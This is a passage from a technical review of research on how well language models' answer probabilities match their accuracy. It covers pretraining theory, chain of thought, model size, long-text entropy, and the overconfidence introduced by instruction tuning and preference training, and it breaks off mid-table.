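| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved that they are easy to represent, but not that they are easy to learn |

The assumption in the middle row comes from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues. They proved, roughly, that if small networks can represent an adjustment, then applying it to the loss-minimizing model among somewhat larger networks would improve the loss very little. Real pretraining doesn't find the true minimum, so their result supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

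The last row adds a condition that the simple 70% example hides. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can only lower its confidence in "Paris" by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished response will mean Paris, given the tokens so far and a candidate for the next one. The adjustment then multiplies that candidate's probability by

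$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

before rescaling. To go from 0.7 to 0.6, $e^{\tau}$ has to be about 0.64. If the first token is "Paris", then $g$ is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it is "Rome", $g$ is 0 and the factor is 1. If it is "It", as in "It's Paris" or "It's Rome", $g$ is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" becomes less likely, "Rome" becomes more likely, and "It" stays where it was, because the response could still go either way.

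A model with access to $g$ can easily calculate these factors. But $g$ describes how the model's own response will end, so the model must be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it writes them. It doesn't need to predict which answer is right. For their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues simplify the condition to whether the model can predict this distribution from the question alone, which is probably when prediction is hardest. Researchers can check this condition without knowing any correct answers.

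The argument also assumes that the model has trained on the kind of question it is tested on. Strictly speaking this is false, since nobody pretrains a model only on trivia questions, but the paper argues that pretraining data is so broad that models behave as if it were true. The model must also be able to tell kinds of question apart. Otherwise it could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, and no adjustment available to it would fix both.

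Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions and answers to them on the internet are often wrong. They didn't test this, but Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, at least when they chose among lettered options.

The same reasoning may explain why language models are more reliably calibrated than image classifiers, some of which are badly overconfident. People who train classifiers mostly care about the error rate and often continue training after the loss on new data has started to rise, while people who train language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises. If so, pretrained language models are calibrated partly because their developers train them this way.

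### Why reasoning before answering can break calibration

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer. On a hard mathematics problem, it usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone. If it could, the reasoning would be unnecessary. So the condition fails in the cases where chain of thought is useful, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration there.

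In the Apple study, pretrained models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on both mathematics datasets. They were underconfident, which has to do with how the study scores answers. It measures confidence as the share of 50 samples that agree on the most common answer, but accuracy depends only on whether that answer is right. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples often disagreed with it. If 30 of the 50 samples reached the right answer on every question and the other 20 reached various wrong ones, confidence would be 0.6, accuracy would be 100%, and the calibration error would be 0.4.

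To correct this, the model would have to favour chains of reasoning that end in the most common answer from the first token, when it can't yet predict which answer that is. The theory explains why the error can persist, but doesn't predict its direction. Instruction-tuned models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems.

The same pretrained models were calibrated on the same datasets when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself isn't the cause. But they got far fewer problems right that way. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't provide both the accuracy that comes from reasoning and well-calibrated agreement between samples.

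### Testing the theory on models of different sizes

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Besides GSM8K and TriviaQA, they used OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics) and SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o).

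The researchers included five solved examples in the prompt for each question and sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. The examples showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) after reasoning. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that blends neighbouring confidence values instead of sorting them into separate bins.

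Nearly all the pretrained models, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. Full sentences can express the same answer in many more ways, but this didn't seem to affect calibration. That is what one would expect if calibration depends on the model's distribution over meanings.

To test the condition about self-prediction more directly, the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They took five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a LoRA adapter on each to go straight from a GSM8K question to the final answer that the original model might give. For a model that normally reasons first, the adapter has to skip the reasoning. They then measured how far the adapter's distribution $q$ was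 from the original distribution of answers, $\pi_x$, on held-out questions:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(b \mid x)\big] - H(\pi_x)$$

Here $b$ is an answer from the original model, and $H(\pi_x)$ is the entropy of its answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. A gap of zero means the adapter predicts the model's answers as well as possible. The original model was well calibrated where the gap was small and poorly calibrated where it was large.

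This is good support for the theory, but there are only 15 points (five models with three styles of answer), all from one family and one dataset. Nearly all the points with a large gap are chain-of-thought runs, so something else about chain of thought could be causing both the large gap and the poor calibration. The one exception is the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, when it answered in full sentences without reasoning. Its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor, as the theory predicts. This also shows that size can matter if a model is too small to predict its own answers.

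To test the effect of scale more broadly, the researchers plotted calibration error against accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale because companies often don't publish how much data and computation went into a model. They found no correlation among pretrained models that answered directly. The test is fairly rough because accuracy also differs between families for reasons other than scale, so plotting all the models together could hide a modest trend within one family. Sampling noise could also hide small differences between models that are all close to calibrated, since an agreement rate estimated from 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.07 when the true rate is 0.5.

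A model can be calibrated without being good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so these results are compatible with the finding that larger models do this better when judging the same answers. They conflict only with the claim that calibration improves with size.

### Why multiple-choice results show a size trend

Nakkiran and colleagues point out that Kadavath and colleagues used a different notion of calibration, based on the probability of the next token, when they measured how calibration changes with model size on questions with lettered answer options.

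The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because the two measures are nearly the same on lettered questions. When a model answers with a single letter, the most common letter's share of many samples estimates that letter's probability. Nakkiran and colleagues describe multiple choice as a special case of their results. A model can also easily predict its answer before writing it when the answer is one token long. If the theory's other assumptions hold, small models should be calibrated on lettered questions too.

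The Pythia results from Zhu and colleagues are better evidence about the source of the difference, because the measure and models were the same throughout. Larger models were better calibrated on lettered MMLU questions, but size hardly mattered on ordinary text, so the difference must come from the task. Ordinary text is what the models trained on, as the theory requires. Exam questions with lettered options probably make up only a tiny part of that text, so miscalibration on them adds very little to the training loss.

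(The Pythia models also showed a size trend when they had to predict names in Wikipedia passages, and those passages are ordinary text. But the researchers tested the models only at positions where a name really did come next, and a model can't always tell this in advance. If "the" is the right prediction 60% of the time after some phrase, a model that gives it 60% is calibrated, but it will look overconfident if one only counts the cases in which a name followed. So this trend may say little about the theory.)

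A more specific suggestion is that small models have trouble connecting an answer with its letter. A model may be able to answer "Jefferson" and still not reliably produce "B". To be calibrated, a model that fails at this should give all four letters about the same probability, but the small Pythia models were too confident in whichever letter they picked. Perhaps the larger ones had learned when to spread their probability over the letters before they learned to choose the right one. This fits the data, but it is conjecture. A proper test would be to give the same small models the same questions with and without letters, which neither Zhu and colleagues nor Nakkiran and colleagues did.

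Removing the letters doesn't always remove the size trend either. *LitCab* (2023) covers models that write their own answers. In the LLaMA and Llama 2 families, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated on answers of a few words. On longer answers, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model was no better calibrated than smaller ones. GPT2-XL, an older and much smaller model, had consistently lower ECE and Brier scores than any of the larger models, including LLaMA-30B, even though the LLaMA models tended to be more accurate. (Low accuracy can by itself make a Brier score look good, so GPT2-XL's result isn't necessarily a sign of good self-assessment.)

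The studies disagree partly because they differ in how many solved examples they put in the prompt. Every evaluation in the Apple study used five, while some multiple-choice comparisons used none. He and colleagues' results show that uncertainty about the answer format distorts zero-shot comparisons between model sizes. But the Pythia models were also given five examples on MMLU, so a lack of examples can explain some zero-shot trends but not the Pythia trend.

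The age of the models probably matters more. The small models in the Apple study include recent ones, such as Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion, which are much more capable than Pythia models of similar size. Recent small models can also be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU, so larger models have little room to improve.

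The comparison in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) shows how much models of the same size can differ. These are the MMLU results for three recent pretrained models with about 8 billion parameters each:

| Pretrained model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.3% | 0.036 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 83.2% | 0.061 |
| Ministral 3, 8B | 69.9% | 0.135 |

The highest ECE is nearly four times the lowest, a bigger difference than size made within any of the three families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. The Ministral result shows that a recent small model isn't necessarily well calibrated. Llama 3.1's ECE is 0.036 here but 0.066 in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results, and its accuracy also differs greatly between the two, so the details of the test can matter as much as model size.

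It isn't clear what improved the recent small models. They were generally trained on far more text for their size, and Zhu and colleagues found that one Pythia model's calibration on MMLU improved during most of its training. But developers also changed the type of text, in some cases adding questions and instructions late in base training, which would make exam questions much more familiar to the models. An experiment that varied the amount and type of data separately could distinguish between these explanations. The results so far support the weaker conclusion that the size trend appears mostly on tasks that were unfamiliar to the small models.

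### Calibration over long stretches of text

The loss-based argument concerns predictions that follow real text. When a model writes at length, it continues from its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes that no human writer would make. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied whether models remain calibrated in this situation and whether size helps.

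They compared two averages. One is the model's entropy, meaning its average loss on text that it generates itself. The other is its average loss on text by people:

$$H(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}\left[-\log \hat{p}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\left[-\log \hat{p}\right]$$

A model is *entropy calibrated* if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. Generated text tends to be repetitive when the entropy is too low and becomes incoherent when it is too high.

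The researchers tested pretrained models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on human text stayed about level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of their own text kept rising, which means that errors accumulated. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the entropy of large models rose about as fast as that of small ones.

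Cao and colleagues fitted a power law for how this calibration error depends on model size. An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means faster improvement:

| Model families | Articles and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.13, going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters would cut the error by only about half. For code, with an exponent of −0.35, the same increase would cut it by more than 80%.

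Their explanation is that human language contains a great many rare words and ideas. A model sees some of them only once in training, occasionally produces one, and then has little experience of how to continue. More data makes the old rarities familiar but also introduces new ones. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common word is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then the chance of producing something that the model saw only once falls with the number $m$ of training examples as

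$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. For the stories, the predicted exponent is −0.10, and at that rate a tenfold reduction in error would need $10^{10}$ times as much data. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33. The predictions are fairly close to the fitted values, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues say.

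Entropy calibration is a different property from the ability to predict one's own correctness. It compares two averages over whole collections of text and doesn't involve questions or right answers. A model could be entropy-calibrated while writing fluent falsehoods. It could also be poorly entropy-calibrated on long stories but have well-calibrated confidence in its short answers to trivia questions. So even though entropy calibration improves slowly with size, this doesn't contradict the Apple results, because short answers leave little room for errors to build up.

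The two studies may still have found the same obstacle. Cao and colleagues prove that one could correct the entropy without increasing the loss on human text if one could predict how much entropy will follow each possible next token. That again means predicting the model's own future output, which is hard to do early in a long text. Chain-of-thought answers are also long, and the pretrained models were underconfident on them, an error in the same direction as excess entropy. Neither study tests whether the two errors have the same cause.

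## What do instruction tuning and preference training do to answer probabilities?

Post-training usually makes a roughly calibrated model overconfident, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to its answers are too high for its accuracy. Researchers have found this in many model families, with both multiple-choice and free-form questions. They agree much less about whether instruction tuning or preference training causes it.

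The best-known early evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D on a subset of MMLU with how often that letter was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. Post-training doesn't seem to have made GPT-4 worse at answering, since the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. OpenAI disclosed little about the post-training except that it included RLHF, so nobody outside the company could tell which part of it hurt calibration.

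In the same year, Tian and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B and found that the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated, so the problem wasn't specific to OpenAI's methods. The chat version had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so this comparison couldn't separate their effects either.

### Separating the weights from the chat template

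People normally use an assistant through a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models don't normally have one. When a study compares a model before and after post-training, both the weights and the prompt therefore usually differ, and either could affect the probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing six open models on MMLU in three ways. They gave the base model a plain text prompt that ended in "Answer:", gave the post-trained model exactly the same prompt, and then gave the post-trained model the question through its chat template. Confidence was the probability of the answer letter. These are the expected calibration errors, along with the error rate in the last condition:

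| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained, template | Error rate, post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

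On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. Using the template raised them by another 1.1 points and 0.027. The Brier score worsened by 0.065 after post-training and by another 0.015 with the template, although higher accuracy would normally improve it. The ECE of P(True) also rose after post-training in all six models, with or without the template, so the damage extends beyond the probabilities of answer letters.

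The error rate is useful because a model that always gives its chosen letter a probability of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. The two Gemma models are practically at this limit when they use the template, so their probabilities contain almost no usable warning of a mistake. The Qwen models are at 80 to 90% of the limit and the Llama models at a little over half. (The paper describes these scores as covering all four options. But the small Gemma model has a Brier score of 0.416, which is only possible if the scores cover just the option it chose.)

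Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the template aggravates it. This is true on average, but the average depends heavily on the small Gemma model. Excluding that model reduces the average effect of post-training from 0.131 to 0.093. In Llama 3.1, the template added about as much miscalibration as post-training. In the smaller model, post-training added 0.051 and the template a further 0.049. In the larger one, post-training added 0.022 and the template a further 0.029.

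These small differences may not be reliable. Of the 18 accuracies, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If so, the template's gain in accuracy amounts to about three questions. A perfectly calibrated model could also easily get an ECE of 0.04 or 0.05 by chance, so this test could hardly distinguish the base models from perfectly calibrated ones. But ECE increases of 0.2 or 0.3 are far too large to be noise.

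### Confident errors in free-form answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found an even larger effect when models wrote their own answers. They tested five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. They generated each answer by always taking the most likely next token, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

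The last two columns below come from their counts of right and wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95:

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base → post-trained | Right when confidence ≥ 0.95, base | Right when confidence ≥ 0.95, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
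| Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the number of errors at this level of confidence, which rose between 10 and 35 times. That exaggerates the change, partly because the base models made so few of these errors (38 to 104 each) and partly because the post-trained models also gave many more right answers with high confidence. But the last two columns show that high-confidence answers also became less reliable. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, about one in 30 was wrong for the base models, compared with between one in ten and one in four for the post-trained models.

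Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in these tests, whereas it rose on MMLU. The fall accounts for part of the increase in ECE. If Llama 3.1's confidence had stayed the same while its accuracy fell by 10 points, its ECE would have risen by about 0.1, roughly 40% of the actual increase. It isn't obvious why accuracy fell, but some of the fall may have come from the prompts rather than any loss of knowledge, because the base models' prompts included solved examples and the post-trained models used their chat templates.

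To check how much the template contributed to the confident errors, the researchers gave three of the post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, template | Post-trained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But only about half of Mistral's increase over its base model remained, a third of Qwen's and 15% of Llama's. These counts don't really support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. I wouldn't rely on the exact shares, because the counts differ from those in the main comparison. Post-trained Qwen3 8B with its template made 1,768 confident errors in that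 comparison and 924 in this one.

Answer length might explain why the template mattered more here than on MMLU. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Rome" with probability 0.3. Its confidence, the geometric mean of its word probabilities, is then 0.3. If it instead writes "The capital of France is Rome" and is certain of every word except the last, its confidence is $0.3^{1/6}$, or about 0.82, even though the answer is just as doubtful. A chat template may well encourage full sentences, so some of the apparent overconfidence could come from averaging over more words.

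Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, provide a comparison that isn't affected by either answer length or accuracy. They let a post-trained model answer questions and took the average probability of its tokens as its confidence. Then they gave the same questions and answers to the base model and calculated the average probability that it assigned to the same tokens. Since both models scored the same text, the number of words and the share of right answers were the same. On TriviaQA, the ECEs were:

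| Post-trained model that wrote the answers | ECE, its own probabilities | ECE, base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 |

The post-trained models were much more overconfident than their base models about the same answers. The base models weren't always well calibrated, with ECEs from 0.16 to 0.32 on three other sets of free-form questions, but in every case they were better calibrated than the post-trained model, usually by a lot. This is good evidence that post-training changes the probabilities themselves. It doesn't show which words get the extra probability, and some of it may go to standard phrasing instead of the name or date that makes an answer right or wrong.

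### Instruction tuning or preference training?

Most of these comparisons treat post-training as a single step. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call their post-trained models "instruction-tuned", but the term covers everything the developers did after pretraining. To find out which stage changes the answer probabilities, researchers need copies of the model saved between stages.

The first two studies to examine the stages separately reached nearly opposite conclusions. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and that the RLHF that followed did not make it significantly worse. Nakkiran and colleagues studied a series of models derived from Mistral 7B and found that the instruction-tuned model was still fairly well calibrated, like the base model, but that the model after DPO was clearly overconfident.

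In the first study, Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA on two instruction datasets cut to the same size: Alpaca, which a GPT model generated from 175 human-written examples, and OpenAssistant, which contains about 11,000 requests and responses from volunteers. Training on Alpaca did more harm. The researchers attribute this to Alpaca's lack of variety, and they show that its responses cluster tightly in meaning while OpenAssistant's are spread more evenly. They acknowledge that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The datasets also differ in many other ways, including who wrote them, so testing the explanation would require an experiment that compares varied and repetitive synthetic data.

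Calibration also got worse with almost every one of the three training passes through the data. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after the first pass, perhaps because it had learned to follow the format of the questions, and became worse only later. Instruction tuning can harm calibration even though it uses the same loss as pretraining. When a model sees the same few thousand responses repeatedly, it can lower its loss by memorizing them and giving them probabilities close to 1, but that confidence isn't justified on new questions.

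Using LoRA instead of training all the weights largely prevented the damage, and ECE often rose by only about 0.001 as the passes continued. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, so RLHF might have been harmless because of its objective or because LoRA limited how much the model could change. The rankings for the reward model came from GPT-4 rather than people, and RLHF started from a model that training on Alpaca had already made overconfident. The RLHF result is therefore fairly weak evidence that preference training in general preserves calibration.

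The Mistral models differ in most of these respects. They belong to the Zephyr family, whose developers trained all the weights at both stages and used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues expected roughly the result they got, because instruction tuning uses a proper scoring rule and DPO does not. Under their theory, there is no particular reason for calibration to survive DPO, though DPO need not make a model overconfident.

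They also measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, while Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) suggests that this difference could matter a great deal. After instruction tuning, scores based on token probabilities tended to shift towards overconfidence, and those based on the consistency of several answers towards underconfidence. A model that learns a standard way of phrasing its answers would produce something like this pattern. If a model that used to vary between "It's Paris", "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" settles on one phrasing, its average token probability goes up, even if it is no more likely than before to answer Paris instead of Rome.

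However, the difference in measures can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because the measures are nearly identical on MMLU's lettered questions and Zhu and colleagues found damage from instruction tuning there too. The repeated passes over a small dataset seem a more likely explanation for the damage on MMLU.

### Following one open model through its stages

Olmo 2, an earlier family from the Allen Institute for AI, is well suited to this question because its developers released a copy of the model after every stage. As *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, they used instruction tuning, then DPO on preference data that included responses from the models in training, and finally reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Tan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA after each stage, with three measures of confidence:

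| Olmo 2 7B after | ECE, average token probability | ECE, semantic entropy | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.163 | 0.258 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.205 |

Measured by token probability, calibration got worse at each of the three post-training stages, and instruction tuning probably worsened it most. Instruction tuning increased expected calibration error (ECE) by more than the other two stages combined, unless the base model's ECE was above 0.11. That would be surprising, because Tan and colleagues count the base model among the well-calibrated ones.

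But by the other two measures, calibration improved at each stage after instruction tuning. For the same model and questions, DPO appears to improve calibration if we look only at stated confidence, and to worsen it if we look only at token probabilities. Rising accuracy could explain some of the improvement, since it lowers the ECE of any overconfident measure, but it can't explain why the ECE of the token probabilities went up.

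The semantic entropy column also fits poorly with the result from Mistral. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping them by meaning, so it is closely related to sampled agreement. Its ECE improved after DPO in Olmo 2, whereas calibration by sampled agreement got much worse after DPO in the Mistral lineage. The two measures aren't identical, and the ECE of semantic entropy is hard to interpret because semantic entropy isn't really an estimate of the chance of being right, even when rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. But DPO might affect different models differently, depending on the preference data, the strength of the training or how much damage instruction tuning had already done.

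Here are the three lineages side by side:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
| Preference training | RLHF with LoRA | DPO, all weights | DPO |
| Measure of confidence | Probability of one token | Sampled agreement | Average token probability |
| After instruction tuning | Worse | About the same | Worse, probably by a lot |
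| After preference training | About the same | Much worse | Somewhat worse |

Huang and colleagues also followed a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters through instruction tuning and preference training, and saw changes at both stages. Instruction tuning reduced the entropy of the model's first token, concentrating probability on fewer ways to begin an answer. Preference training then increased the leading token's margin over the others. These changes are closer to those in Olmo 2 than to the findings of either earlier study, and they suggest that more than one stage may be responsible. Instruction tuning narrows the distribution and preference training can narrow it further, but how much each contributes depends on the details of the training.

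### What would settle the question

In all of these lineages, the stages differ in both data and objective. If calibration gets worse after DPO, the cause could be the DPO loss, the responses used in that stage, or the additional training.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. It compares copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on identical data with instruction tuning's supervised loss, DPO or reinforcement learning. The supervised version had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with an AUROC of 0.785 for the DPO version. This supports the view that the objective matters. But the model had already been post-trained, and the training data covered the test tasks and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers. Supervised training on such exercises directly teaches calibrated self-assessment,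 which ordinary instruction tuning doesn't do, so the supervised result may be weak evidence about how assistants normally become overconfident.

A more decisive test would have two parts. The first would measure every saved copy of several models, from the base model onwards, using the same questions and prompts, with and without the chat template. It would report accuracy, ECE and AUROC, and calculate both token probabilities and sampled agreement for the same questions, so that a difference between measures wouldn't be mistaken for a difference between training stages. Every copy would also score one fixed set of answers, as in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, to keep accuracy and answer length constant.

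This part would require no new training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists freely available model lineages with separate checkpoints after instruction tuning and after DPO, including Olmo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3 at 7 billion, Tülu 3 at 8 billion and Zephyr. These are enough to test whether the Mistral and Olmo 2 results disagree because of the models or because of the measures.

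The second part would need new training runs, because the existing lineages all apply preference training after instruction tuning and use different data for each. One could train two copies of the same instruction-tuned model for the same number of steps, one with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and the other with ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses alone. If only the DPO copy became more overconfident, the preference objective would be responsible. If both did, the responses or the additional training would be the more likely cause. Repeating this with and without LoRA would show whether Zhu and colleagues' reassuring result for RLHF depended on LoRA. Varying the number of passes over the instruction data would show how much of the harm from instruction tuning is due to memorization.

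*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) already uses a similar design for reasoning models, with copies of one Qwen2.5 model trained on the same mixture of problems by different methods. It compares supervised training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers and distillation from a larger model, but not preference training. The model it begins with had also already been post-trained, so all the copies start with any damage from the original instruction tuning.

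## Why does preference training make models overconfident?

Instruction tuning may also contribute to overconfidence, but researchers have offered more specific explanations for how preference training could cause it. One is that the training objective moves probability towards whichever answer earns the higher reward. Another is that reward models give higher scores to replies that express more confidence. A third is the chat format, since models report more confidence in an answer when it appears in their own turn of the conversation. These explanations apply to different measures of confidence, so all could be partly right.

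### How maximizing reward concentrates probability

For any prompt $x$, one can rewrite the RLHF objective, with its penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1, and training can't change it. The KL term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best model under this objective. $\pi^*$ gives each answer its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$. DPO has the same optimum.

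Suppose a calibrated model splits its probability 60/40 between answers A and B on some group of questions, and A is right for 60% of them. The reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of A then rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, from 1.5 to 11.1, and A's probability rises from 60% to about 92%. But A is still right only 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by about 32 percentage points.

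Concentrating probability would be harmless if the reward model reliably identified the right answer. If it always gave the right answer a reward 1 higher than the wrong one, the trained model would give A 92% when A is right and B 83% when B is right. The model would then be underconfident, because its preferred answer would always be correct. In this example, training makes the model overconfident if the reward model favours the right answer less than about 88% of the time.

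Honest preference data can still break calibration. Suppose people always prefer the right answer, but neither the model nor the reward model can tell which of these questions have A as the answer. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons. The usual assumption about how rewards relate to preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

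A 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41, and the odds of A rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$. A's probability therefore rises from 60% to 69% with $\beta = 1$, 77% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. Supervised training on the same right answers would leave it at 60%, because its loss is a proper scoring rule. Preference training uses the same evidence twice, since the starting model's 60% already reflects how often A is right and the reward then adds to it.

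The formula is more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) used an initial $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.05 in its RLHF runs. At those values, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by $e^{100}$ or $e^{20}$ at the optimum, so real training must stop well short of the optimum.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". The paper is about minority opinions, not right and wrong answers. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, for example, a trained model might choose apples 90% of the time. (With $\beta = 1$, this would happen if the starting model chose apples about 79% of the time.) Without any KL penalty, the optimal model gives all the probability to the response with the higher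 reward, even if only 51% of people prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues point out that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the KL penalty carries over the starting model's biases. Others had blamed such distortions on reward models that were too simple or badly trained. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards varied responses, so that the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which matches people's preferences exactly. In the 60/40 example, this would leave A at 60%. But matching preferences calibrates the model only if people prefer answers in proportion to how often those answers are right, and people also choose answers for their tone and length.

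*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, applies the idea to calibration. It argues that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses will also put nearly all of it on one letter in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that letter is right.

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three were DPO-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (Tülu 3), Olmo 2 and Mistral, and the fourth was Vicuna, which they list as an RLHF model. All four were overconfident, but the researchers had chosen them partly for their poor calibration, so the results can't show how common the problem is. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B assistant because it was decently calibrated in their tests and its training stages weren't clearly separated.

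Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is ordinary supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (school science), with a loss on the answer letter only. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same collections and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a science exam that was not in the training data:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | ECE on ARC-Challenge, before → after |
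|---|---|---|---|
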